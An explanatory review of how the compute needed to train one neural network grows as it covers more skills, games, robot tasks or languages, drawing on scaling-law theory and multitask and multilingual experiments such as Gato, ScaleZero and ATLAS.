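The growth rate n^(2+a) applies only when a developer adds ever rarer skills to a system. Suppose a network has learned the thousand most common skills and the developer adds a new one that comes up as often as the tenth most common. The network will learn it early in the run, so it needs room for one more skill but hardly any extra training time.

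A skill in this sense is also much smaller than a task. Translating a contract might use thousands of skills, most of which also help to summarise it. Twice as many tasks may therefore require far fewer than twice as many skills, and the model gives no way to convert the number of tasks into the number of skills.

### Tests on parity puzzles

Michaud and colleagues tested their model on an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity. In ordinary sparse parity, a network receives a string of zeros and ones and must output whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. It must learn from examples which positions matter. If they are the first, third and fourth, the answer for 10110 is "odd". The multitask version contains many of these puzzles, each with its own randomly chosen positions, and extra digits at the start of the string indicate which puzzle to solve.

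The problem suits the purpose because the positions for one puzzle can't be inferred from those for another, and the experimenter can make each puzzle as common or as rare as the theory requires. Michaud and colleagues used 500 puzzles, each with three relevant positions out of 100, and set a to 0.4. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The average loss fell smoothly as they added neurons or data, but the loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. Larger networks solved more puzzles, roughly in order of frequency.

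Rare puzzles took less time to learn than the theory predicts. Learning time was proportional to 1/frequency^0.81, rather than 1/frequency. At a = 0.4, doubling the number of puzzles would therefore multiply compute by about 4.4 instead of 5.3, if the number of parameters grows as the theory predicts. Michaud and colleagues also found that the benefit of extra parameters differed somewhat from the prediction, possibly because a larger network is easier to train and also has more capacity.

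Nam and colleagues explain why learning time depends on frequency. In their model, the fraction of skill k that the network has learned after time T is

1 / (1 + B e^(−r p_k T)),

where p_k is the skill's frequency and B and r are constants. This fraction stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and then levels off near 1. Frequency and time appear only as a product, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long.

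They fitted the constants to a network that learned a single puzzle, then predicted when a network with five puzzles would learn each one. The predictions were close. They estimated that a puzzle took about 800 examples and four hidden neurons to learn. In a small transformer, the learning times for five puzzles also grew as k^(1+a). However, five puzzles is a small number for inferring how costs grow, and when neurons were scarce, the networks sometimes learned a rarer puzzle instead of a more common one.

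Liu and colleagues found that the growth rate also depends on the training method. In plain gradient descent, a network's parameters move in proportion to the error signal, and a rare skill contributes a weak signal. Sign gradient descent moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the signal only for the direction. A common skill determines nearly all the directions until the network has learned it. Its signal then fades, and the network learns the next skill in full-sized steps, even if that skill is very rare.

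In their simplified model of this process, learning a second skill took about twice as long as learning the first, no matter how rare the second one was. Training time then grows in proportion to the number of skills. If the number of parameters also grows in proportion, compute grows as n², and the extra factor of n^a disappears. Adam, a widely used training method, falls between the two predictions. When Liu and colleagues trained real networks on 500 parity puzzles with the best-performing versions of Adam, the loss also tended to fall at rates between the two.

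In theory, giving each skill a separate block in a network of fixed size reduces training time further, so that it grows only as √n, because the skills no longer compete over the direction of each training step. But the designer has to know in advance how to divide the work into skills, and the same difficulty prevents a developer from balancing the data.

### Evidence from language models

The two accounts of training time make different predictions about language models. If rare skills take as long to learn as Michaud and colleagues assume, the loss should fall more slowly with extra data than with extra parameters. Under sign gradient descent, the two exponents should be equal. DeepMind's Chinchilla models had a parameter exponent of 0.34, from which the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25. DeepMind estimated the data exponent at 0.28, but according to Liu and colleagues,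 a later analysis of the same results found 0.37, which is closer to equal exponents. The evidence therefore leans towards n², but this conclusion rests on one set of models and depends on the later analysis being right.

Michaud and colleagues looked for the skills in Pythia, a family of language models from EleutherAI. Across six of the models, the loss was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.083. They left out the seventh model, the largest, because it didn't fit this trend. If the theory holds, the frequency of the k-th most common skill should be proportional to k^−1.083.

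To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens whose error signals would change the model's parameters in similar ways, on the assumption that such tokens use the same skill. Many of the groups made sense. In one, for example, the model had to continue a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell as k^−1.24, which is compatible with −1.083 only because the method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2. When they tried the method on parity puzzles with a known exponent of −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

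Michaud and colleagues also examined how well the models predicted individual tokens. Some predictions improved suddenly at a certain model size, as the theory requires, but most improved gradually. This could mean that most tokens depend on many skills, or that skills aren't separate pieces. They call the assumption of separate pieces probably their riskiest. They also treat skills as independent, although some presumably build on others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a more general theory in which networks learn skills gradually and in parallel. It appears to include the theory of Michaud and colleagues as a special case.

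If 0.083 is the right value for language, doubling the number of skills multiplies compute by 4.2, slightly more than the factor of 4 under the n² rule. However, each doubling reduces the removable loss only slightly. Halving that loss would take about 4,000 times as many skills and tens of millions of times as much compute.

Such long extrapolations are risky even when the exponent is accurate for the models measured. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) fitted a formula whose exponents can change at certain scales. This formula predicted the results of held-out training runs considerably more accurately than formulas with fixed exponents.

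### More ways for the data to vary

Breadth might also make a problem more complicated without adding separate skills. A photograph of a face has thousands of pixels, but if the face only turns from side to side and nods up and down, two numbers can describe every picture. The *intrinsic dimension* of data, d, is the number of independent ways the data vary, which is two in this example. Sharma and Kaplan argue that d determines how quickly extra parameters reduce error.

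They imagine a network dividing the range of possible inputs into small cells and fitting a simple function in each. If the cells have sides of length s, covering a d-dimensional range takes about s^−d of them, so halving the sides takes 2^d times as many. The number of parameters N grows with the number of cells. A common kind of network fits a flat piece to a curved surface in each cell, which leaves an error proportional to s² and a squared error proportional to s⁴. Putting the two together gives

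error ∝ N^(−4/d).

Reducing the squared error tenfold therefore takes 10^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is 100 times as many when d is 8 and 10,000 times when d is 16. The theory assumes unlimited data and doesn't cover compute, but Sharma and Kaplan note that error often falls at a similar rate with extra data. If the training data have to grow as fast as the parameters, compute rises 10,000-fold when d is 8 and 100-million-fold when d is 16.

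Adding tasks doesn't necessarily raise the dimension d. A hundred unrelated tasks that each vary in eight ways still need only eight-dimensional cells. The generalist needs a hundred times as many cells as a specialist, so its parameters grow in proportion to the number of tasks and the exponent stays at 4/8. The dimension rises only when the right answer depends on a combination of things that used to vary separately. For instance, a robot that must choose its grip based on both an object's shape and the wording of a command faces a problem with more dimensions than if its choice depended on only one of them.

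Sharma and Kaplan tested a version of this point. They used networks with three or six inputs to generate artificial problems, then added the outputs together and trained new networks to imitate the sum. When they combined two three-input problems, the data had about six dimensions, but the error fell as fast as it would for three. When they combined a three-input problem with a six-input one, the error fell at the rate for six. A network can apparently handle separable problems separately, so that only the hardest one sets the exponent. This worked because the combined answer was a simple sum, and it is less clear what happens when the parts of a problem interact.

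The formula fit artificial problems with 2 to 19 inputs well. It also matched the results for small image classifiers on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, but the trends on three other image collections were less clear. It was far off for language. The rate at which loss falls in GPT-type models implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 inside GPT-2. A single passage of about a thousand tokens gave a dimension of only about 7.

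The theory sets only a minimum rate of improvement. Networks can improve faster when the data have extra structure, so the result for language doesn't contradict the theory. But the minimum is of little practical use, because at the minimum rate for 90 dimensions, reducing the loss tenfold would take more than 10²² times as many parameters, compared with about 10¹³ times as many at the rate observed in language models. The method used to measure dimension also becomes less reliable above about 20 dimensions.

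### Tasks that compete for neurons

In the models so far, a network with K times as many parameters has room for K times as many unrelated tasks. *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts neurons instead, which can make breadth appear to require more compute. In its model, the parts of a complex task compete for neurons, and the loss on each part is inversely proportional to the number of neurons it gets. Each part's share of the neurons stays the same as the network grows.

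Song and colleagues based the model on very small experiments. In one, a network with 1,000 neurons in its hidden layer had to square two unrelated numbers. Each active neuron worked on only one of the numbers. The share of active neurons working on each number depended on how much importance training gave that number, and it stayed nearly constant as the number of active neurons rose. The researchers kept the network the same width and changed the number of active neurons by varying how strongly training rewarded accuracy relative to a penalty on large weights.

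For ten equally important and unrelated tasks, the model requires ten times as many neurons as a specialist has. In a network with several fully connected layers, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so making each layer ten times wider takes about 100 times as many parameters. If the generalist also trains on ten times as much data, training it takes 1,000 times as much compute as training one specialist and 100 times as much as training all ten, which would make b equal to 3. Most of the extra parameters connect neurons that work on different tasks, so removing those connections would reduce the number of parameters to ten times a specialist's.

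Real networks may be less wasteful, because a single neuron can help represent several concepts. Song and colleagues did not see this overlap in their experiment with two numbers, perhaps because the network was so large for such an easy problem. Liu and colleagues studied a model in which the skills have to overlap because there are more of them than the network has dimensions. With 1,000 skills whose frequencies fell as 1/k, the loss fell as the size of the network to the power −0.34, whereas the quantization model predicts no improvement in that case. But overlap can also hurt performance. When they trained a network with ten dimensions on 100 skills, it failed to learn some of them and did worse than random guessing on others.

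The resource model has had little testing on large networks. Song and colleagues assume that developers make language models deeper as they make them wider, and derive a loss that falls as the number of parameters to the power −1/3. This is very close to Chinchilla's exponent of −0.34, though they acknowledge that "it could be a pure coincidence". They also conclude that making models wider without making them deeper should reduce the loss faster, which other researchers could test.

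The resource and quantization models also make different predictions about what happens when a developer adds a task to a network without enlarging it. Suppose a network divides its neurons equally among ten tasks. The resource model predicts that adding another task will reduce each task's share of the neurons from 1/10 to 1/11 and raise the loss on each of the original ten by 10%. According to the quantization model, the network loses only its rarest skills and performs the common ones as well as before.

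## Interference between tasks in games and robots

Video games and robot exercises are useful for studying interference because every task has a score, and a developer can train either one network per task or one network for all of them. Published results seem to conflict, largely because the studies control for different factors. A shared network can match a specialist that has trained the same amount on a given game, but score lower than a specialist of the same size. It can also match the scores of a group of specialists after using several times their compute.

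### How two tasks interfere

A neural network learns through many small changes to its parameters. For any one task, the *gradient* lists how quickly the loss would rise if each parameter increased, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. When tasks share a network, training adds their gradients and moves the parameters against the sum. Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, define two tasks as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between their gradients is negative. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

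Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y, which both start at 0, and the losses on two tasks are

A: (x − 1)² + (y − 1)²

B: (x + 3)² + (y − 1)².

Both tasks require y to be 1, but A requires x to be 1 and B requires it to be −3. The gradients at the start are (−2, −2) for A and (6, −2) for B, with a cosine of about −0.45. Their sum is (4, −4), so a training step of a tenth of that size in the opposite direction moves x from 0 to −0.4 and y from 0 to 0.4. The loss on B falls from 10 to 7.12, while the loss on A rises from 2 to 2.32. Training settles at x = −1 and y = 1, where each task has a loss of 4, so A ends up worse than before training.

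Two specialist networks would each reach a loss of 0, with four parameters in total. A shared network with three parameters would also reach 0 if it used one y for both tasks and a separate x for each. In this example, one extra parameter removes the interference and still leaves the shared network smaller than the two specialists combined. Real networks have millions of parameters, and nobody knows beforehand which of them the tasks should share.

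Tasks can also compete for capacity. If a network can store 1,000 facts and two tasks each need 800, with none in common, it will lack 600 of the 1,600 however well it is trained. A larger network solves this, but in a dense design it can lead to the K² growth in training compute estimated earlier.

Pu and colleagues observed interference in UniZero, an existing design that learns to predict how a game will unfold and uses the predictions to plan its moves. They trained one UniZero network on eight Atari 2600 games. It soon mastered Pong and stayed good at it, but its score in Seaquest, a much more complicated game, rose at first and then collapsed. At the same time, many of its neurons almost stopped responding to any input, and the numbers in its internal description of the game grew out of control. Pu and colleagues think that the gradients from easy games overwhelmed those from hard ones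 until the network lost much of its ability to learn. If so, the problem comes from how the network was trained, and a larger network of the same kind might have it too.

### Early generalists and their teachers

Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind trained Gato, the best-known early generalist of this kind, on 604 tasks (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). A single network with 1.18 billion parameters played games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It processed words, image patches, button presses and joint movements as tokens, and learned control tasks by imitating recordings of other agents. On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, it scored over half as high as the agent it had imitated, on a scale where random play scores zero.

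Gato reached the average human score or better on 23 Atari games. Reed and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture on 51 Atari games alone, and it beat the average human on 44 of them. In the other seven games, the agents that supplied its training recordings also scored below the human average.

This comparison holds the number of parameters equal and shows that 1.18 billion are enough to play 51 games well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of interference. Atari made up about a fifth of Gato's training mix, so the Atari-only network got at least five times as much Atari in each training step. Some of the gap between 23 games and 44 may come from too little Atari training, which a longer run could fix. Reed and colleagues expected a larger Gato to do better, but had kept it small so that it could control a real robot without delay.

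Other results for Gato suggest that interference depends on how much the tasks differ. A version with 79 million parameters, a fifteenth of the full size, learned all 50 tasks in a simulated robot-arm set and succeeded 96.6% of the time. But when the researchers left the Atari game Boxing out of the training data and then fine-tuned several versions of Gato on it, a network with no earlier training did better than all of them. They suspect that Boxing looked too different from the other data for the earlier training to help.

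In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network with 200 million parameters to play 41 Atari games. They scored each game on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human gets 100%. The network averaged 126% over the middle half of the results, compared with 101% for the recordings it learned from. They had the resources for only one training run, so they could not measure how much the score varies by chance.

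By the 6ND rule, this network and Gato each took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. Lee and colleagues used all of it on Atari, whereas Gato also had to learn several hundred other tasks. Specialists trained on one game each still scored higher than the 41-game network. But the specialists used different learning algorithms, and the comparison didn't match model size or compute, so it can't establish whether the generalist scored lower because it was trained on many games.

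Robot assembly gives a closer comparison of accuracy. In *AutoMate*, Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2024) collected 100 pairs of parts in which a robot has to fit a plug into a socket. They trained a specialist for each pair in simulation, and about 80 of the specialists succeeded roughly 80% of the time or more. They also trained a generalist for 20 pairs, which succeeded more than 80% of the time. On a real robot, with 20 pairs and 200 attempts for each approach, the specialists succeeded 86.5% of the time and the generalist 84.5%, a difference of four attempts that could easily be chance.

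Training one network on all 20 tasks reduced accuracy very little, but it took extra compute. The generalist first learned by imitating specialists and then improved through its own trial and error, so its training added to theirs. Gato and the 41-game network also depended on recordings from agents that other researchers had trained on individual tasks. If the teachers' training is included, a generalist made this way uses more compute than the specialists alone, and b is above 1 however well it performs. The method can still make sense when the recordings already exist, or when a factory robot has room for only one network.

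### Equal size

In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) held model size and data equal more carefully. A world model is a network that predicts what a game will show next from what has happened so far and which button the player presses. Kim recorded 100,000 moves in each of 26 Atari games, roughly two hours of human play per game. Some models learned one game each, and others learned all 26 together.

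The single-game model predicted better than the shared model in all four games for which Kim plots the comparison. Both models had 24 layers of the same width and were trained on the same recordings of each game. Competition for capacity would produce this result, because the shared model has to fit 26 games with as many parameters as each specialist uses for one. The 26 specialists together have 26 times as many parameters, so comparing models of equal size is a severe test for the generalist, though it would be fair for someone who wants to run only one game on a small device.

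Kim then made the models bigger. Extra layers helped the single-game models in 12 of the 26 games and made little difference in six. In another six, including Alien and Breakout, bigger models eventually memorised the recordings and got worse at predicting play they hadn't seen. In the remaining two, bigger models did worse at first and then better. Once the shared model was large enough to fit its training data almost perfectly, further growth improved its predictions or left them unchanged in every game, up to about 1.2 billion parameters.

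Kim argues that variety in the training data keeps a large model from memorising any one game. A small follow-up experiment supports this. When trained on 100,000 frames of the game Amidar, a 24-layer model made worse predictions than a 12-layer one. When Kim replaced half of the frames with frames from another game, Assault, predictions for Amidar kept improving up to 48 layers and became worse only at 96. Replacing half with frames from Gopher had a much weaker effect. Kim calls these results preliminary because they cover only two pairs of games.

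This is an advantage for the generalist, and it affects compute. A developer who wants the best specialist for each game has to find the right size for it, and Kim tried seven sizes per game. If the developer can't predict the right size in advance, those trial runs should count toward the specialists' total compute.

According to Kim, though, scale alone doesn't yet overcome the interference between tasks, and the individual models still had the lowest losses. The largest shared model was about 16 times the size of a 24-layer specialist, so it would need about 16 times as much compute per token to run. But it was still smaller than 26 such specialists combined, which have nearly 2 billion parameters. Kim's experiments don't show whether a shared model with as many parameters as all the specialists combined would catch up.

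### Equal practice

Choe, Sullivan and Suárez (2024), in *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents*, kept the amount of practice equal instead. They built small games inside one simulated world, in which up to 128 characters look for food, fight and explore. In one game the last team standing wins, in another each team protects its king, and in a third the players race to the centre of the map. The researchers trained a specialist for each game and a generalist for several games at once. Both kinds of agent learned by trial and error, without recordings from earlier agents.

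The players compared had taken about the same number of steps in the game under test, not counting the generalist's steps in other games. In the first experiment, which used three games with all the world's features switched on, the generalist beat the specialists in two games, even with fewer steps, and roughly equalled the specialist in the third. In the second, which used five simpler games, it beat the specialists in four and roughly equalled the specialist in the fifth. Practice at one game evidently helped with the others, or at least did no harm.

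That result favours breadth, but it ignores the steps the generalist took in the other games. Total training time is a fairer comparison for someone who needs all the games. Every run used the same kind of desktop computer with a single graphics processor (GPU). The three-game generalist trained for 400 million steps in 37 hours and 17 minutes, while three specialists with 100 million steps each took 30 hours in total. The five-game generalist also trained for 400 million steps, but took 16 hours and 17 minutes, compared with 20 hours and 15 minutes in total for the five specialists.

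Training the generalist took 24% longer than training the specialists in the first case and 20% less time in the second. The first figure probably overstates the extra training time needed to cover more tasks, because the generalist was already ahead in two of the three games with less practice and could perhaps have stopped sooner.

These games also made it unusually easy to share learning between tasks. They have the same world, the same kinds of character and many of the same rules, so a player that has learned to find water in one game can do it in several others. Atari games share little beyond the console. In the third game of the first experiment, even the best player completed fewer than 16% of the assignments, so the "roughly equal" results there were all weak.

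### Equal scores

Pu and colleagues changed UniZero's design to reduce interference and called the result ScaleZero. They compared one ScaleZero network trained on 26 Atari games with 26 UniZero networks trained on one game each. All the networks learned by playing, without expert recordings. In the table, 0 stands for random play and 1 for human play.

| System | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
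| 26 separate UniZero networks | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| One UniZero network for all games | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| One ScaleZero network for all games | 0.39 | 0.16 |

ScaleZero recovered all the performance lost through sharing when measured by the mean score, but none of it when measured by the median. Pu and colleagues attribute the low median to a few games that are hard to explore or have unusual rules, such as Private Eye. But a median barely depends on how bad the worst scores are, so the shortfall may well extend to more ordinary games. ScaleZero appears to have gained a lot in a few games while staying somewhat below the specialist's level in a typical game.

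The results on other tasks were also close. On 18 exercises in which a simulated body has to balance, walk or reach for something, the generalist had a mean of 770 points against the specialists' 787, but a median of 887 against 875. The gaps on individual exercises were much larger. The generalist scored 574 against the specialist's 811 at spinning an object with a finger, and 501 against 400 at swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. In four text adventures, it tied with the specialists three times and lost once, by 280 points to 295.

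These comparisons did not use equal compute. The specialist for each Atari game took 7 hours on one GPU, so all 26 took 182 GPU-hours. ScaleZero took about six days on eight GPUs of the same type, or about 1,152 GPU-hours, which is more than six times as much for about the same mean score. The amount of play may also have differed, since the benchmark allows 100,000 moves per game and Pu and colleagues describe their budget as 100,000 to 300,000 steps.

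These networks and the minigame players learned without teachers, so their training times give a rough value for b in the formula cK^b. The values below are calculated from the reported times, with c as the average time for one specialist.

| Tasks | Number | Specialists together (GPU-hours) | Generalist (GPU-hours) | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games (ScaleZero) | 26 | 182 | 1,152 | 1.6 |
| Balancing and walking (ScaleZero) | 18 | 54 | 384 | 1.7 |
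| Text adventures (ScaleZero) | 4 | 52 | 288 | 2.2 |
| Minigames, all features | 3 | 30 | 37 | 1.2 |
| Minigames, simpler | 5 | 20 | 16 | 0.9 |

For ScaleZero, b falls between 1 (the value for a simple package of specialists) and 2 (the value for unrelated tasks in a dense network), except in the text adventures, where it is 2.2. That is the least reliable of the three figures because it comes from only four tasks, and with so few, any overhead unrelated to breadth raises b a great deal.

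All the ScaleZero figures probably overestimate the computation that breadth requires. GPU-hours include time processors spend waiting for the games or for one another, and a run on eight processors has more waiting than a run on one. The published durations are also rounded to whole days. Pu and colleagues also gave the Atari generalist a larger network for processing screen images, although this change had made no significant difference in an early test on eight games. Nobody seems to have tried to find the least computation a generalist needs to match the specialists, which is the number needed for the formula.

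The ranking reverses when the systems are compared by memory. The Atari generalist has 366 million parameters, about eight times as many as one specialist but less than a third of the 1.14 billion in all 26 specialists combined. Most of the generalist's parameters are unused on any given input, but the central part of its network still uses about 56 million, compared with 14 million in a specialist. Playing one game therefore takes roughly four times as much arithmetic in that part.

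### Whether interference is a fixed cost

Interference between tasks depends heavily on the training method, so it isn't a fixed consequence of training one network on many tasks. Lee and colleagues tried several ways to train one network on the same 41 games. The best method trained the network to predict the next action and score in a recording, much as a language model predicts the next word. With this method, scores rose steadily as the network grew from 10 million parameters to 200 million. With conservative Q-learning, an older method that estimates the long-run value of each action, larger networks did no better, and their scores dropped sharply when the researchers fine-tuned them on new games. Researchers who tested only the older method might have concluded that one network can't learn all 41 games.

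Pu and colleagues tested five changes to the shared UniZero network on eight games:

- Telling the network which game it was playing sped up learning in the easy games but did little for the hard ones in the end.
- A different network for reading the screen made no significant difference.
- A limit on the size of the numbers in the network's internal description prevented the collapse but held back its final scores.
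- Reweighting the gradients to reduce conflicts helped in some games and not in others, and it made each training step about 40% slower.
- A mixture of experts, which lets different games train different parameters, helped most and kept far more of the neurons active.

The success of the last change fits the two-parameter example, where separate copies of x removed the conflict. Pu and colleagues measured less conflict between gradients in the layers they had replaced and in neighbouring layers. They also derived an upper limit on the conflict that is lower for a mixture of experts than for a dense layer. The measurements are better evidence, because an upper limit doesn't show how much conflict will occur.

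The evidence that size removes interference is weaker than it first appears, because specialists often improve with size too. Reed and colleagues compared versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better after the same number of training tokens. To show that interference shrinks, the gap between generalist and specialists has to narrow as both grow, and neither Reed and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues made that comparison. Kim trained both kinds of model at several sizes and found that the specialists kept their lead, though with very little data per game and a shared model no larger than 1.2 billion parameters.

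Developers seem able to reduce interference between tasks, but the remedies take more compute, whether as extra parameters, slower training steps or longer runs. The amount seems to depend on how much the tasks have in common. Interference was small or absent among minigames set in the same world. It was severe for a dense network on unrelated Atari games, where a better design removed its effect on the mean score but not on the median.

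Some of that compute is avoidable. A generalist normally keeps practising every task until training ends, including those it mastered early. Pu and colleagues instead dropped each balancing or walking task once the network reached a set score on it, and added small blocks of new parameters for the remaining tasks. The network then needed 28.5% less practice to reach the specialists' level. If training time fell in proportion, the generalist for those 18 tasks would take about 275 GPU-hours instead of 384, still five times the specialists' combined time.

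## How compute grows with the number of languages and media

Languages give the most direct measurement of how compute grows with breadth, because researchers can add them to a model one at a time and test each in the same way, by how well the model predicts ordinary text. In the largest study of this kind, the exponent b in the formula cK^b was 0.97, so training one model for ten languages takes about as much compute as training ten single-language models. The exponent appears to be higher for models that handle text, images and speech together.

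### The curse of multilinguality

In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained networks of one fixed size on 7 to 100 languages and tested whether each network could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 languages to 15 raised the scores, especially in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, performance fell across all languages. The researchers called this rise and fall the "curse of multilinguality". Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

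A bigger network removed part of the loss. When Conneau and colleagues made the network 1.25 times as wide, it did as well with 30 languages as the original had done with 7. The parameters in a layer grow with the square of its width, so the wider network handled more than four times as many languages with at most about 1.6 times as many parameters. A network 1.5 times as wide still did not match that performance with 100 languages. Conneau and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the shared vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, which left fewer tokens for each language.

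Later researchers disagreed about the cause of the decline. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes experiments with a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, so each added language left less text for the others. It attributes the decline mainly to limited model capacity and poor-quality text, and less to the number of languages. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) draws on more than 10,000 models and 252 languages. It reports that adding text in similar languages helped languages with little text of their own, but adding multilingual text consistently hurt languages that had plenty.

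A shortage of text can't fully explain why performance falls as languages are added. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) covers a narrow task, rewriting informal spellings in standard form. A model of fixed size usually did best with one to four languages. With 12, performance fell by about 40% even though each language added training data, and by about 52% when the total amount of data stayed the same.

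The effect is strongest in small models. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) explains that languages share many parameters but each also needs some of its own, and a small model runs out of parameters sooner. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) tested finished models that were given further training in several languages, and found that adding languages generally helped or did no harm. The one clear exception was a model with 0.6 billion parameters that had to write commands for other software, which got slightly worse after four or five languages, while models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters did not.

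### A formula for adding languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, worked out how much larger a model has to be to avoid this decline. They carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, used text in more than 400 languages and tested the models in 48. For the effect of the number of languages, they trained models of 11 sizes on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text from each. They then fitted this formula:

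L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β.

L is the loss on one language, K is the number of languages in the mixture and D is the number of training tokens in that language, so the mixture has KD tokens in total. The other symbols mean the same as in the ordinary scaling law, except that L∞ replaces E. The formula reduces to that law when K is 1.

Of the two new exponents, φ is positive if languages compete for parameters, and ψ is negative if each language needs less text of its own when others are present. Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so both effects occur.

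Suppose a developer multiplies the number of languages by r and wants the loss on each to stay the same. Keeping both fractions in the formula constant does this. The number of parameters must then grow by r^(φ/α), and the text per language changes by r^(ψ/β). The total text grows by r^(1+ψ/β), because there are r times as many languages. If the original model made the best use of its compute, this is also the cheapest way to keep the loss constant. By the 6ND rule, training compute therefore grows by

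r^(1 + φ/α + ψ/β).

A shorter account by Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), also called *ATLAS*, gives the figures for doubling the number of languages. The model needs 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much text in total, which is 83% as much per language. Compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.18 × 1.66 = 1.96. The base-2 logarithm of 1.96 is 0.97, the same exponent that Longpre and colleagues report.

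| Languages | Specialists' training compute | Generalist, by ATLAS | Generalist, by the K² rule | Generalist's size, in specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2c | 1.96c | 4c | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10c | 9.3c | 100c | 1.7 |
| 50 | 50c | 44c | 2,500c | 2.5 |

Compute grows slightly less than linearly with the number of languages, far below the K² rate for unrelated tasks in a dense network. Most of the difference arises because ten languages need only 1.7 times as many parameters as one, rather than ten times as many. In terms of the earlier calculation with shared parts, ten languages share about 92% of their parameters but only 51% of their text.

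The exponent isn't precise enough to show that one multilingual model takes less training compute than separate ones. The published figures imply that β is about 0.15, so if ψ were −0.03 instead of −0.04, the exponent would be 1.04. Longpre and colleagues also found that a model trained only on one language, with a vocabulary made for that language, used compute more efficiently than multilingual versions. This difference, which was largest for English, could easily cancel an 11% saving on 50 languages.

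The savings in memory are much larger. A single model for 50 languages has about 2.5 times as many parameters as one specialist, whereas 50 specialists together have 50 times as many. However, for a person who uses only one language, the single model needs about 2.5 times as much compute per token as a specialist.

The formula also assumes that there is enough text in every language. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 770 million of Swahili, so training a large model would require repeating the Swahili text many times. They left repetition out of this formula for simplicity, though their other fits show that text helps the model less each time it is repeated.

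### Which languages help one another

Longpre and colleagues also made a table of how much each of 38 languages helps or hurts the others. To score one pair, they trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of the target language and noted its loss. They trained a second model on equal amounts of the target language and another language, and counted the tokens T that it needed to reach the same loss. With d standing for the 42 billion tokens, the score is

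2 − T/d.

A score of 0 means the second model needed 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them in the target language, so the other language made no difference. A score of 1 would mean that text in the other language was as useful as text in the target language. The researchers measured fewer than 100 of the 1,444 entries this way and estimated the rest from how a multilingual model's losses changed when they trained it further on one language at a time.

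Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help one another, as do Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main version of the table, and French was for 16. But help often goes one way: across all pairs, how much one language helps another barely predicts how much it is helped in return. The scores are fairly symmetrical, however, between languages that share a family and a script.

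The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so adding a second language usually slowed learning. The score combines the help from extra text with the competition for parameters in a model of fixed size, so this result need not contradict the negative ψ. Larger models had better scores, as expected if competition is part of the cause.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script helps because the languages can use the same vocabulary entries. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) fits that explanation. Pixel language models read text as images and have no vocabulary, and adding languages in a familiar script hurt the original languages about as much as adding languages in new scripts did. A larger model recovered all the losses and outperformed the version with fewer languages on every benchmark.

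### Two hundred languages and a mixture of experts

Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, tested whether a mixture of experts could reduce the competition between languages. They trained 64 configurations on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages. Some were dense networks, and others had up to 32 experts, of which each token used one.

One study compared models that used the same number of parameters per token and the same amount of training text per language, so training compute grew no faster than the number of languages. Going from 12 languages to 200 raised the loss on the original 12, but the increase was 83% smaller in a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts than in a dense model. The mixture-of-experts models needed much more memory, since the largest stored 21 billion parameters but used only 1.15 billion on each token.

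Their results also give reasons not to apply the 0.97 exponent far beyond 50 languages. Their predictions became more accurate after two changes to the formula, one of which let the benefit of extra parameters vary with the number of languages. They also found that, after languages were added, a model could regain its original average loss while still performing worse on many of the original languages. A developer who promises that no language will get worse may therefore need more compute than is needed to restore the average loss.

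### Starting from a multilingual model

A developer who wants a model for only one language can train it from scratch or fine-tune a multilingual one. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches, using multilingual models they had trained on 1 trillion tokens in 420 languages. Fine-tuning performed better at first. For models with 2 billion parameters, training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

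By the 6ND rule, this crossover comes at 1.7 × 10²¹ to 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The compute needed to reach it grows roughly as N^1.65, where N is model size, so doubling the model size roughly triples the compute. The paper gives two values for the constant in front of N^1.65, and only the smaller, about 1.1 million, fits these measurements. Longpre and colleagues do not explain the differences between languages, and they warn that the crossover depends on how long the multilingual model was trained and on what text.

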